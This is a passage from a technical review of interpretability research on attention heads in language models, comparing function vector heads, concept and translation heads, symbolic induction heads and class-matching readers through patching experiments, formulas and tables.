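To separate the two contributions, Feucht and colleagues adapted an experiment from *Separating Tongue from Thought* (Dumas, Wendler and colleagues, 2024). The original experiment patched whole hidden states from one translation prompt into another, whereas Feucht and colleagues patched only the outputs of selected heads.

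Each prompt shows five translated word pairs and a sixth word to translate. The two prompts have different words to translate, different source languages and different target languages. Feucht and colleagues save the outputs of the selected heads at the last token of one prompt and insert them at the last token of the other, repeating this for each token that the model generates. The table illustrates the two effects with a made-up example, in which the head outputs come from a prompt for translating "chien" (dog) from French to English and go into a prompt for translating "Buch" (book) from German to Russian.

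| Outputs inserted into the German–Russian prompt | Answer | Word | Language |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | книга | book | Russian |
| FV heads | book | book | English |
| Concept heads | собака | dog | Russian |

Patching FV heads changes the language of the answer and keeps the word, while patching concept heads does the opposite. In one example, a prompt asks for the Italian translation of the Spanish "niño" (child). Inserting the concept head outputs from this prompt into one that translates Japanese into Chinese makes Llama-2-7b answer with the Chinese word for "child". The effect is strongest with about 80 heads, or 8% of the model's total. Removing about that many concept heads also best separates translation from the copying of random tokens.

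The FV score uses average outputs, so it cannot show whether FV heads also carry the particular word in a prompt. The patched outputs here come from a single prompt, so they could have carried that prompt's word. The answer kept its original word, so either the FV heads carry little information about the particular word in a prompt or other heads outweigh what they carry.

However, the effects vary with the languages. Patching FV heads from the French–English prompt into the German–Russian one switches the answer to English, but patching them from the Spanish–Italian prompt into the Japanese–Chinese one does not switch it to Italian. Feucht and colleagues tried patching concept heads with three combinations of languages, and it worked least well from French–English into German–Russian, where FV patching works best. The two effects are therefore clearest on different prompts, and the table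 above shows a clearer contrast than any single combination does.

### Whether FV heads specify the language

The model may also have switched to English because English is its default language, even if the inserted FV outputs didn't promote it. Inserting outputs from the French–English prompt replaces the original ones, which may have caused the model to answer in Russian.

*Translation Heads* (Lasnier, Zebaze and colleagues, 2026) gives some reason to take this explanation seriously. The study used activation patching to find heads in Gemma-3-12B that carry the target language when the model translates whole sentences. When 1% of the model's heads, chosen from these, were removed, translation out of English failed, with several languages mixed in the same sentence. Translation into English stayed in English. English output therefore seems to depend much less on language heads than output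 in other languages does. Replacing the FV outputs in the German–Russian prompt with an average over unrelated tasks would test this explanation. If the answer still came out in English, the inserted outputs would not be the cause.

Opiełka and colleagues have evidence that doesn't depend on English as a default. On their "salty" prompt, which mixes antonyms with French translations, function vectors from French antonym prompts raised the probability of the first pieces of French words for "sweet" by 31 and 27 percentage points in Llama 3.1 70B. But vectors from Spanish prompts shifted the model toward French answers almost as much, so the vectors may encode something like "not English" rather than "French". The effect was also negligible in their two smaller models, which are close in size to those Feucht and colleagues studied.

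FV heads probably do more in translation than carry the target language. Lasnier and colleagues also looked for heads that carry the requirement to preserve meaning, which they call translation heads. To find language heads, they replaced the example translations with correct translations into other languages. To find translation heads, they replaced the example translations with unrelated sentences in the right language. They then patched in each head's average output from intact prompts, much as in the FV score, and measured the change in the log probability of the right token.

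The two groups were mostly separate. For the top 5% of heads in each, the Jaccard coefficient was 0.13, so about 23% of each group was also in the other. Two random groups of that size would have a coefficient of about 0.03. Adding the average outputs of about 1% of heads from each group made the model translate about as well without instructions or examples as it did with instructions. The model translated much worse when the added outputs came from only one group.

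The translation heads differ from concept induction heads, though the two are easy to confuse because both have to do with meaning. The translation heads' average output comes from many different sentences, so it cannot hold the meaning of any particular one. It causes the model to produce an equivalent of the source sentence, so it is more like a function vector. The method of Lasnier and colleagues therefore seems to split the translation task itself into two parts, a language and an instruction to preserve meaning. The concept heads in Llama-2-7b supply the particular word that the instruction applies to.

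### How one head can have both roles

If FV heads and concept heads have different roles, it may seem odd that the same head ranks first for both in the Llama models. But a head's output is a vector, and it can carry several kinds of information at once. As a simplification, write the output on a prompt with task $t$ and word $w$ as

$$a(t, w) = u_t + v_w$$

where $u_t$ depends only on the task and $v_w$ only on the word. Averaging over many words leaves $u_t$ plus a constant, so a head with a large, useful $u_t$ can get a high FV score. The concept copying prompts contain no few-shot task, and what differs from one of them to another is the word to copy. A high score there depends mostly on $v_w$. A head in which both parts are large can rank first on both lists, although the two parts affect the answer differently.

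The patching results support different roles for the two groups as wholes. The top head belongs to both groups, so Feucht and colleagues replaced its output in both experiments. The language changed in one experiment and the word in the other, so the difference must come from the heads that the groups do not share. This is stronger evidence for separate roles than a low overlap would be, because it holds even when the groups share their most important head.

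The shared head's contribution is less certain. Patching it alone would show whether it changes the word, the language or both. Leaving it out of both groups, much as in ablation with exclusion, would show how much effect the remaining heads have on their own.

Because of the shared head, whether FV heads and induction heads are separate depends partly on how induction is defined. Yin and Steinhardt count only the copying of single tokens as induction. If induction also includes copying whole words, the top FV head in each Llama model is an induction head too. The weak correlations suggest that this broader definition would not merge the two groups, but they do not show how many heads would belong to both.

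### Concept heads during training

Feucht and colleagues also tracked the copying scores during the training of OLMo-2-7b and Pythia-6.9b, which have public checkpoints. In OLMo-2-7b, some of the top concept heads had high token copying scores before they became concept heads. Feucht and colleagues suggest that concept heads might develop from token heads, but the pattern is less clear in Pythia-6.9b.

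This resembles the change from induction head to FV head that Yin and Steinhardt saw in Pythia. The plots follow only the top four heads of each kind in each model, so they leave out other heads that copied tokens early on. But the token copying score measures copying directly, so a fall in it is better evidence than a fall in attention that a head has stopped copying.

A gradual change in what the model treats as a unit might also produce this pattern. Early in training, before a model has learned that "w", "ax" and "wing" form a word, a head can copy only the separate tokens. Once earlier layers combine them, the same head could copy the whole word with little change to its own weights. Feucht and colleagues make the related suggestion that some heads in finished models may just copy the next "thing", whether a token or a word. A head that worked this way should still copy random tokens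 at the end of training, so its token copying score should stay high.

Token copying may not be a necessary stage in the development of concept heads or FV heads. In an appendix, Şahin and colleagues report that the HAPAX model can develop both. Some copying remained in that model, so its concept heads could still have started as weak token heads.

Token heads seem to become concept heads in OLMo-2-7b and FV heads in a different model, Pythia. These might sometimes be the same change measured with different scores, since one head can rank first on both the concept and FV lists. Measuring token copying, concept copying and FV scores at the same OLMo-2-7b checkpoints would show whether heads that come to copy whole words also come to carry task information, and which ability appears first.

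## Heads that match on a class or a variable instead of a token

The concept induction heads in *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* differ from ordinary induction heads in what they copy. Other heads may differ in what they match, such as the class of a sentence or a token's role in a pattern. If FV heads matched classes or roles, FV heads and induction heads would be versions of one mechanism. The standard induction score would still separate them, because it is measured on random tokens, which have no classes or roles to match.

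### Symbolic induction heads

In *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025) give a model examples made of three random tokens. (This is a different group from the one that sorted heads by task recognition and task learning.) The third token repeats the first under the ABA rule and the second under the ABB rule. After "lamp rust lamp" and "corn pile corn", "fish gate" should continue with "fish". Llama 3.1 70B gets 95% of such prompts right with two examples.

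Literal induction cannot solve this task. Neither "fish" nor "gate" has occurred before, and the prompt ends with a separator that earlier came before both the second and the third token of each example. Yang and colleagues propose that three kinds of head solve it in sequence:

1. In early layers, symbol abstraction heads attend from the third token of each example to the earlier copy of it. They write down the role of that copy, so the second "lamp" now carries the information "same as the first token".
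2. In middle layers, symbolic induction heads attend from the end of the prompt to the third token of each example and collect this role.
3. In later layers, retrieval heads use the role to find the right token in the unfinished example, here "fish", and copy it.

To find the heads that carry a role, they used pairs of prompts with the same answer in different roles. One prompt follows ABA: "lamp rust lamp, fish gate". The other follows ABB: "rust lamp lamp, gate fish". The answer to both is "fish". They then took a head's output from the end of the second prompt and patched it into the first. If the head carries the word "fish", the answer should stay the same. If it carries the role "second token", the answer should change to "gate". The head's score is

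$$s = \big[f^*(\text{gate}) - f^*(\text{fish})\big] - \big[f(\text{gate}) - f(\text{fish})\big]$$

where $f$ is a word's logit in the original run and $f^*$ is its logit after patching.

When Yang and colleagues removed the top-scoring heads of any of the three kinds, the probability of the right answer quickly fell to zero. Removing low-scoring heads from the same layers had this effect only when almost no heads were left.

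Symbolic induction heads seem to match on position, although their name suggests that they match on a role. Yang and colleagues compared the heads' queries, keys and values across prompts. The queries and keys mainly represented a token's position within its example, while the values represented its role. So the heads seem to find the third token of each example by position and pass on an abstract variable. Testing them on examples of varying length would show whether they can match on anything other than position.

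### How these heads score on the two standard tests

Across the heads of Llama 3.1 70B, the symbolic induction score correlates at 0.11 with the prefix-matching score and at 0.86 with the FV score. Yang and colleagues conclude that symbolic induction heads and ordinary induction heads are "disjoint sets", and that symbolic induction heads and FV heads are "essentially the same set".

The first conclusion does not follow from a low correlation. Suppose that 20 of the model's 5,120 heads score 16 standard deviations above the mean for symbolic induction, 14 above it on the FV score and 1.75 above it for prefix matching. If the other heads add nothing, the correlations are

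$$\frac{20 \times 16 \times 14}{5{,}120} \approx 0.88 \qquad \text{and} \qquad \frac{20 \times 16 \times 1.75}{5{,}120} \approx 0.11$$

These values are close to the reported ones, but all 20 heads would rank well above the typical head for prefix matching. Yin and Steinhardt found this pattern for FV heads, so the two studies may agree.

The second conclusion is better supported, but only for this task. According to the first version of the paper, Yang and colleagues computed FV scores on 50 ABA prompts and 50 ABB prompts, not on a broad set of tasks. Both scores therefore measure the effect of patching a head at the end of the same kind of prompt. Many of the same heads should score highly on both, since a head that carries the rule should help in either test.

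Yang and colleagues also found the three-stage pattern in letter-string analogies and in verbal analogies with antonyms or synonyms. Heads' scores on the letter strings correlated moderately to highly with their scores on the ABA and ABB rules. Correlations involving the verbal analogies were lower and sometimes negative, even between antonyms and synonyms. So the heads that act as symbolic induction heads on random tokens are not necessarily the ones that perform the antonym task, which is closer to the tasks Todd and colleagues used to define FV heads.

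When Yang and colleagues computed FV scores at the third token of each example instead of at the end of the prompt, the scores correlated at 0.47 with the symbol abstraction scores and only 0.06 with the symbolic induction scores. They take this to mean that early heads compute the task information for each example and later heads combine it. This fits the finding in *How Few-Shot Examples Add Up* that a weighted sum of single-example vectors closely approximates the full function vector.

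A model can also learn the rule without symbolic induction heads. In the preprint *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, Li and Webb (2026) trained transformers with the dimensions of the smallest GPT-2 only on ABA and ABB prompts. The models developed symbol abstraction heads, but not the other two kinds. Instead, the final token's residual stream held the two query tokens in separate subspaces, which later layers rotated according to the rule until the right token was in position to become the output. Each prompt had only one example, so the models had nothing to combine across examples, which may be why no symbolic induction heads formed.

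### Class-matching readers

The heads that Gao and Gao (2026), in *A Circuit for In-Context Learning*, describe are closer to induction heads. In this November 2026 preprint, they study Qwen3-4B, SmolLM3-3B and Llama-3.2-3B on prompts that give sentences arbitrary labels. Suppose that complaints carry the label "bar" and compliments the label "foo", and that the prompt ends with the unlabeled sentence "The train was late again" and an arrow. In Qwen, the model reaches "bar" as follows:

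1. At each label in the examples, about twenty heads in layers 10–23 attend back to the preceding sentence and write its class into the label's residual stream. A "bar" after a complaint now holds both its own identity and the class "complaint".
2. At the final arrow, the model works out the class of the new sentence. Two heads in layers 22 and 23 do much of this work.
3. About ninety heads in later layers compare that class with the classes stored at the labels. They attend most to the labels that followed complaints and copy "bar". Gao and Gao call these heads readers.
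4. Heads in the last six layers, together with MLPs, turn most of what the readers collected into the answer. About a third of it affects the logits directly.

An ordinary induction head uses the same arrangement, but with the previous token's identity instead of the sentence's class. Gao and Gao call the readers "induction heads keyed on a class".

They measured effects on the margin, the log probability of the right label minus that of the other label. To separate the match from the copy, they changed the prompts in two ways. First, they swapped "foo" and "bar" throughout, and 86% of the effect on the margin passed through the labels' values in layers 21–29. Second, they replaced one example sentence with a sentence of the opposite class. This lowered the margin by 2.87 nats, and patching in only the labels' keys from those layers reproduced 2.35 nats of that drop. Replacing the example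 with a sentence of the same class changed the margin by only 0.08 nats. The readers therefore select a label by the class of its sentence and copy the label's identity.

Gao and Gao tested the readers themselves by flipping the class of a sentence and patching the outputs of twenty readers from the changed prompt into the original. The table gives the share of the total effect that these heads accounted for.

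| Model | Labels "quil" and "zorp" | Labels such as "foo" and "bar" |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 60% (1.08 of 1.80 nats) | 57% (0.54 of 0.95) |
| SmolLM3-3B | 105% (2.16 of 2.05) | 117% (1.52 of 1.30) |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 45% (0.86 of 1.92) | 53% (0.46 of 0.86) |

Shares above 100% are possible because other components partly counteract the readers. The role is spread over many heads. Removing any one reader from Qwen lowers the margin by at most 0.09 nats, while removing twenty lowers it by 0.74.

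Which heads count as readers depends on the labels. When Gao and Gao used meaningful labels such as "animal" and "food", the heads they had identified with arbitrary labels kept only a quarter to a half of the effect of the examples. In Qwen, they had to add 110 heads, including more readers, to recover nearly all of the effect. The number of heads that are both readers and FV heads would therefore depend on the labels as well as the cutoff.

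### When the readers attend to nothing useful

A reader can match classes and still contribute little if most of its attention goes to the first token of the prompt. Let $N$ be the number of labels and $n$ the number that followed a sentence of the query's class. Gao and Gao write the share of a reader's attention that goes to the $n$ matching labels as

$$m = \frac{n e^{L}}{n e^{L} + (N - n) + r + e^{L_0}}$$

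where $L$ is the head's match score for a matching label, $L_0$ is its score for the first token, and $r$ is the contribution of the remaining tokens. Both scores are relative to a label that does not match.

With invented values of $N = 12$, $n = 6$, $L = 2$, $r = 4$ and $e^{L_0} = 16$, the matching labels get about 63% of the attention. If $L_0$ rises by 3, they get about 12%, although the ratio of attention on matching labels to attention on other labels stays the same. With constants fitted to each head, the formula fits most readers' attention on prompts of one length, but overestimates their attention to matching labels on longer prompts.

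In the three models, a signal at the final arrow changes $L_0$ depending on whether any label has repeated. When every label is different, the readers attend mostly to the first token and the model often gives no label. In Qwen, part of this signal comes from sixteen early heads that attend from a label to earlier copies of the same label, so the class-matching readers depend partly on heads that match literal tokens.

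In Llama-3.2-3B, the sixteen heads with the highest generic induction scores keep the attention of middle-layer readers on the first token. Removing these sixteen heads raises the margin by about a nat. They make up 2.4% of the model's 672 heads, close to the usual top 2% set. One would not expect the strongest induction heads to suppress the readers if the readers were simply induction heads with a broader match.

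The result also seems to conflict with Crosbie and Shutova's finding that removing induction heads from a larger Llama model sharply lowers accuracy on tasks with the labels "Foo" and "Bar". But their letter task depends on noticing repeated tokens, and recognizing a sentence's class does not. The type of prompt may matter too, and Gao and Gao do not specify which prompts produced the one-nat increase. In Qwen, removing the top induction heads moved the repetition signal from −20.9 to −7.4 on prompts where every label was different, about a third of the way to its value when labels repeat (+18.3). On prompts with repeated labels, the removal lowered it only to 14.0. If Llama behaves similarly, its induction heads may hold the readers back mainly when no label repeats.

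Another set of heads, which Gao and Gao call brakes, suppresses the label the model saw most recently. Removing 24 of them from Qwen raised the margin by 1.39 nats, compared with 0.22 for random heads, but left the model biased toward the last label. In Llama, the increase was 1.90 nats, compared with 0.12 for random heads. Like Wang's cancellers in Pythia, the brakes suppress answers that other heads support. Because the readers favor recent labels, the brakes also correct for the order of the examples.

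### When class matching appears in training

Gao and Gao followed the behavior through training in OLMo-2, using six checkpoints of the 1-billion-parameter model and five of the 7-billion-parameter model. Both models already copied repeated labels at their first checkpoints, after 21 billion tokens for the 1B model and 42 billion for the 7B model. By then the 7B model also withheld labels on most prompts without repeats, which the 1B model began to do between 315 and 839 billion tokens. Class matching came last, appearing in the 7B model by 630 billion tokens but never in the 1B model, even after 4 trillion.

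This resembles the order in Pythia, where induction heads come before FV heads, but the timing is very different. FV heads appear in Pythia after roughly 34 billion tokens. If class matching takes as long to develop in Pythia as in OLMo-2, Pythia's FV heads cannot depend on it. Pythia 1.4B also performed at chance on Gao and Gao's task at all six checkpoints they tested, yet it has one of the highest FV scores in Yin and Steinhardt's study.

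These dates describe what the models could do, not when particular heads formed. Each point comes from thirty prompts per type, and the measure of class matching is the margin on prompts where every label is different. Even in trained models, readers shift attention away from the labels on these prompts, and Qwen3-4B's margin is only 0.24 nats. The 1B model could have weak readers that this test misses, although its margin was negative at every checkpoint.

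The order may also depend on the training data. Gao and Gao trained a model with 3.4 million parameters only on labeled examples, and one or two heads in its last layer became readers. The signal that turns readers off appeared only when the answers to prompts without repeated labels were unpredictable, so that copying a label from the examples never helped.

### Whether matching explains a vector that works without examples

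Class-matching heads explain how a model retrieves an arbitrary label from its prompt, but not how a function vector makes a model name capitals when the prompt has no examples, because such a prompt has no labels to read. Even when prompts contain examples, the average output of these heads would be a poor function vector, because averaging over prompts with different answers cancels the preference for any one label.

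Gao and Gao do not measure the overlap between readers and FV heads. They compare function vectors to the representation of the query's class, which two other heads write before the readers use it. But this representation changes with each query, so averaging it would lose the information the readers use.

Symbolic induction heads do better on this test because the role they carry is the same for every prompt that follows the rule. Wessel (2026), in the ICML workshop paper *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit*, averaged the outputs of 29 heads in Gemma-2-2B over ABA prompts with ten examples, summed them, and added the result to prompts with no examples. She did the same for ABB. A prompt without examples contains only two tokens and their separators, so nothing in it indicates the rule.

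| Condition | Accuracy on ABA | Accuracy on ABB |
|---|---|---|
| No examples, no vector | 1% | 11% |
| Vector added | 86% | 89% |
| Vector added, symbolic induction heads removed | 65% | 89% |
| Vector added, retrieval heads removed | 13% | 29% |

The vector fully replaces the symbolic induction heads for ABB and partly replaces them for ABA, but it needs the retrieval heads to turn the rule into an answer. Wessel multiplied the vector by 25 before adding it, so the result does not show that it works at strengths that occur in normal runs. A random vector of the same length reduced ABA accuracy to 0.5%, so strength alone does not explain the effect.

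This experiment removes the examples and adds the vector directly to the residual stream, so the symbolic induction heads have nothing to match across examples. Matching explains how these heads extracted the rule from the original prompts. The vector's effect comes from what they extracted and from the later heads that use it. An ordinary induction head's average output on random text has no comparable use, because it mixes unrelated tokens.

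The answer was also already in the prompt, as one of two tokens, so the vector only had to indicate which to copy. To name a capital, the model also has to retrieve a fact from its weights, and Wessel's experiment does not show that the same kind of vector could trigger that retrieval.

Both cases extend the idea of induction, but in different ways:

| Head | How it finds the earlier token | What it passes on | Relation to the FV score |
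|---|---|---|---|
| Induction head | Matches the current token | The token that followed | FV heads rank high on induction, but the top sets share few heads |
| Class-matching reader | Matches the class of a sentence | The label that followed | Not measured |
| Symbolic induction head | Mostly by position within the example | The role of the answer | Correlation of 0.86 on ABA and ABB prompts |

The readers differ from induction heads mainly in what they match, but nobody has shown that they are FV heads. The symbolic induction heads have high FV scores on one task, but they also pass on a different kind of information than induction heads do. The idea that FV heads are induction heads with a more abstract match combines the readers' similarity to induction heads with the symbolic induction heads' high FV scores.

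Results from GPT-2 are a further reason not to equate FV heads with symbolic induction heads. Yang and colleagues tested thirteen models, and only the four GPT-2 models did poorly on the ABA and ABB rules. They also found no robust evidence in these four of symbol abstraction heads, which supply the roles that symbolic induction heads use. But Yin and Steinhardt built working function vectors from the FV heads of all four.
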